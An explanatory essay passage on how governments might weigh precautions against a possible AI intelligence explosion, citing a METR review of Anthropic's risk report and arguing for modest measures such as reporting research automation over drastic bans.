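A government can reasonably prepare for an intelligence explosion that it thinks unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units. The measure is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent, which is far too low for the government to believe that the disaster will happen.

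METR applied a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which is useful only if models reach it before they become dangerous.

The objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to require action, and nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in fifty. Precautions also have drawbacks, including delayed medicines, greater government power over research, and less money to fight poverty. Thorstad adds that later generations may be richer and better informed, so it can make sense to leave distant threats to them.

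Waiting is a good policy only if the danger is distant or will give plenty of warning, and a fast takeoff might come soon and with little warning. The case for waiting is much stronger against drastic measures than against modest ones. Requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research would be a small burden and would help settle the dispute, so it makes sense even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. A long ban on new models would need much stronger evidence, because the losses it caused would be certain and large.
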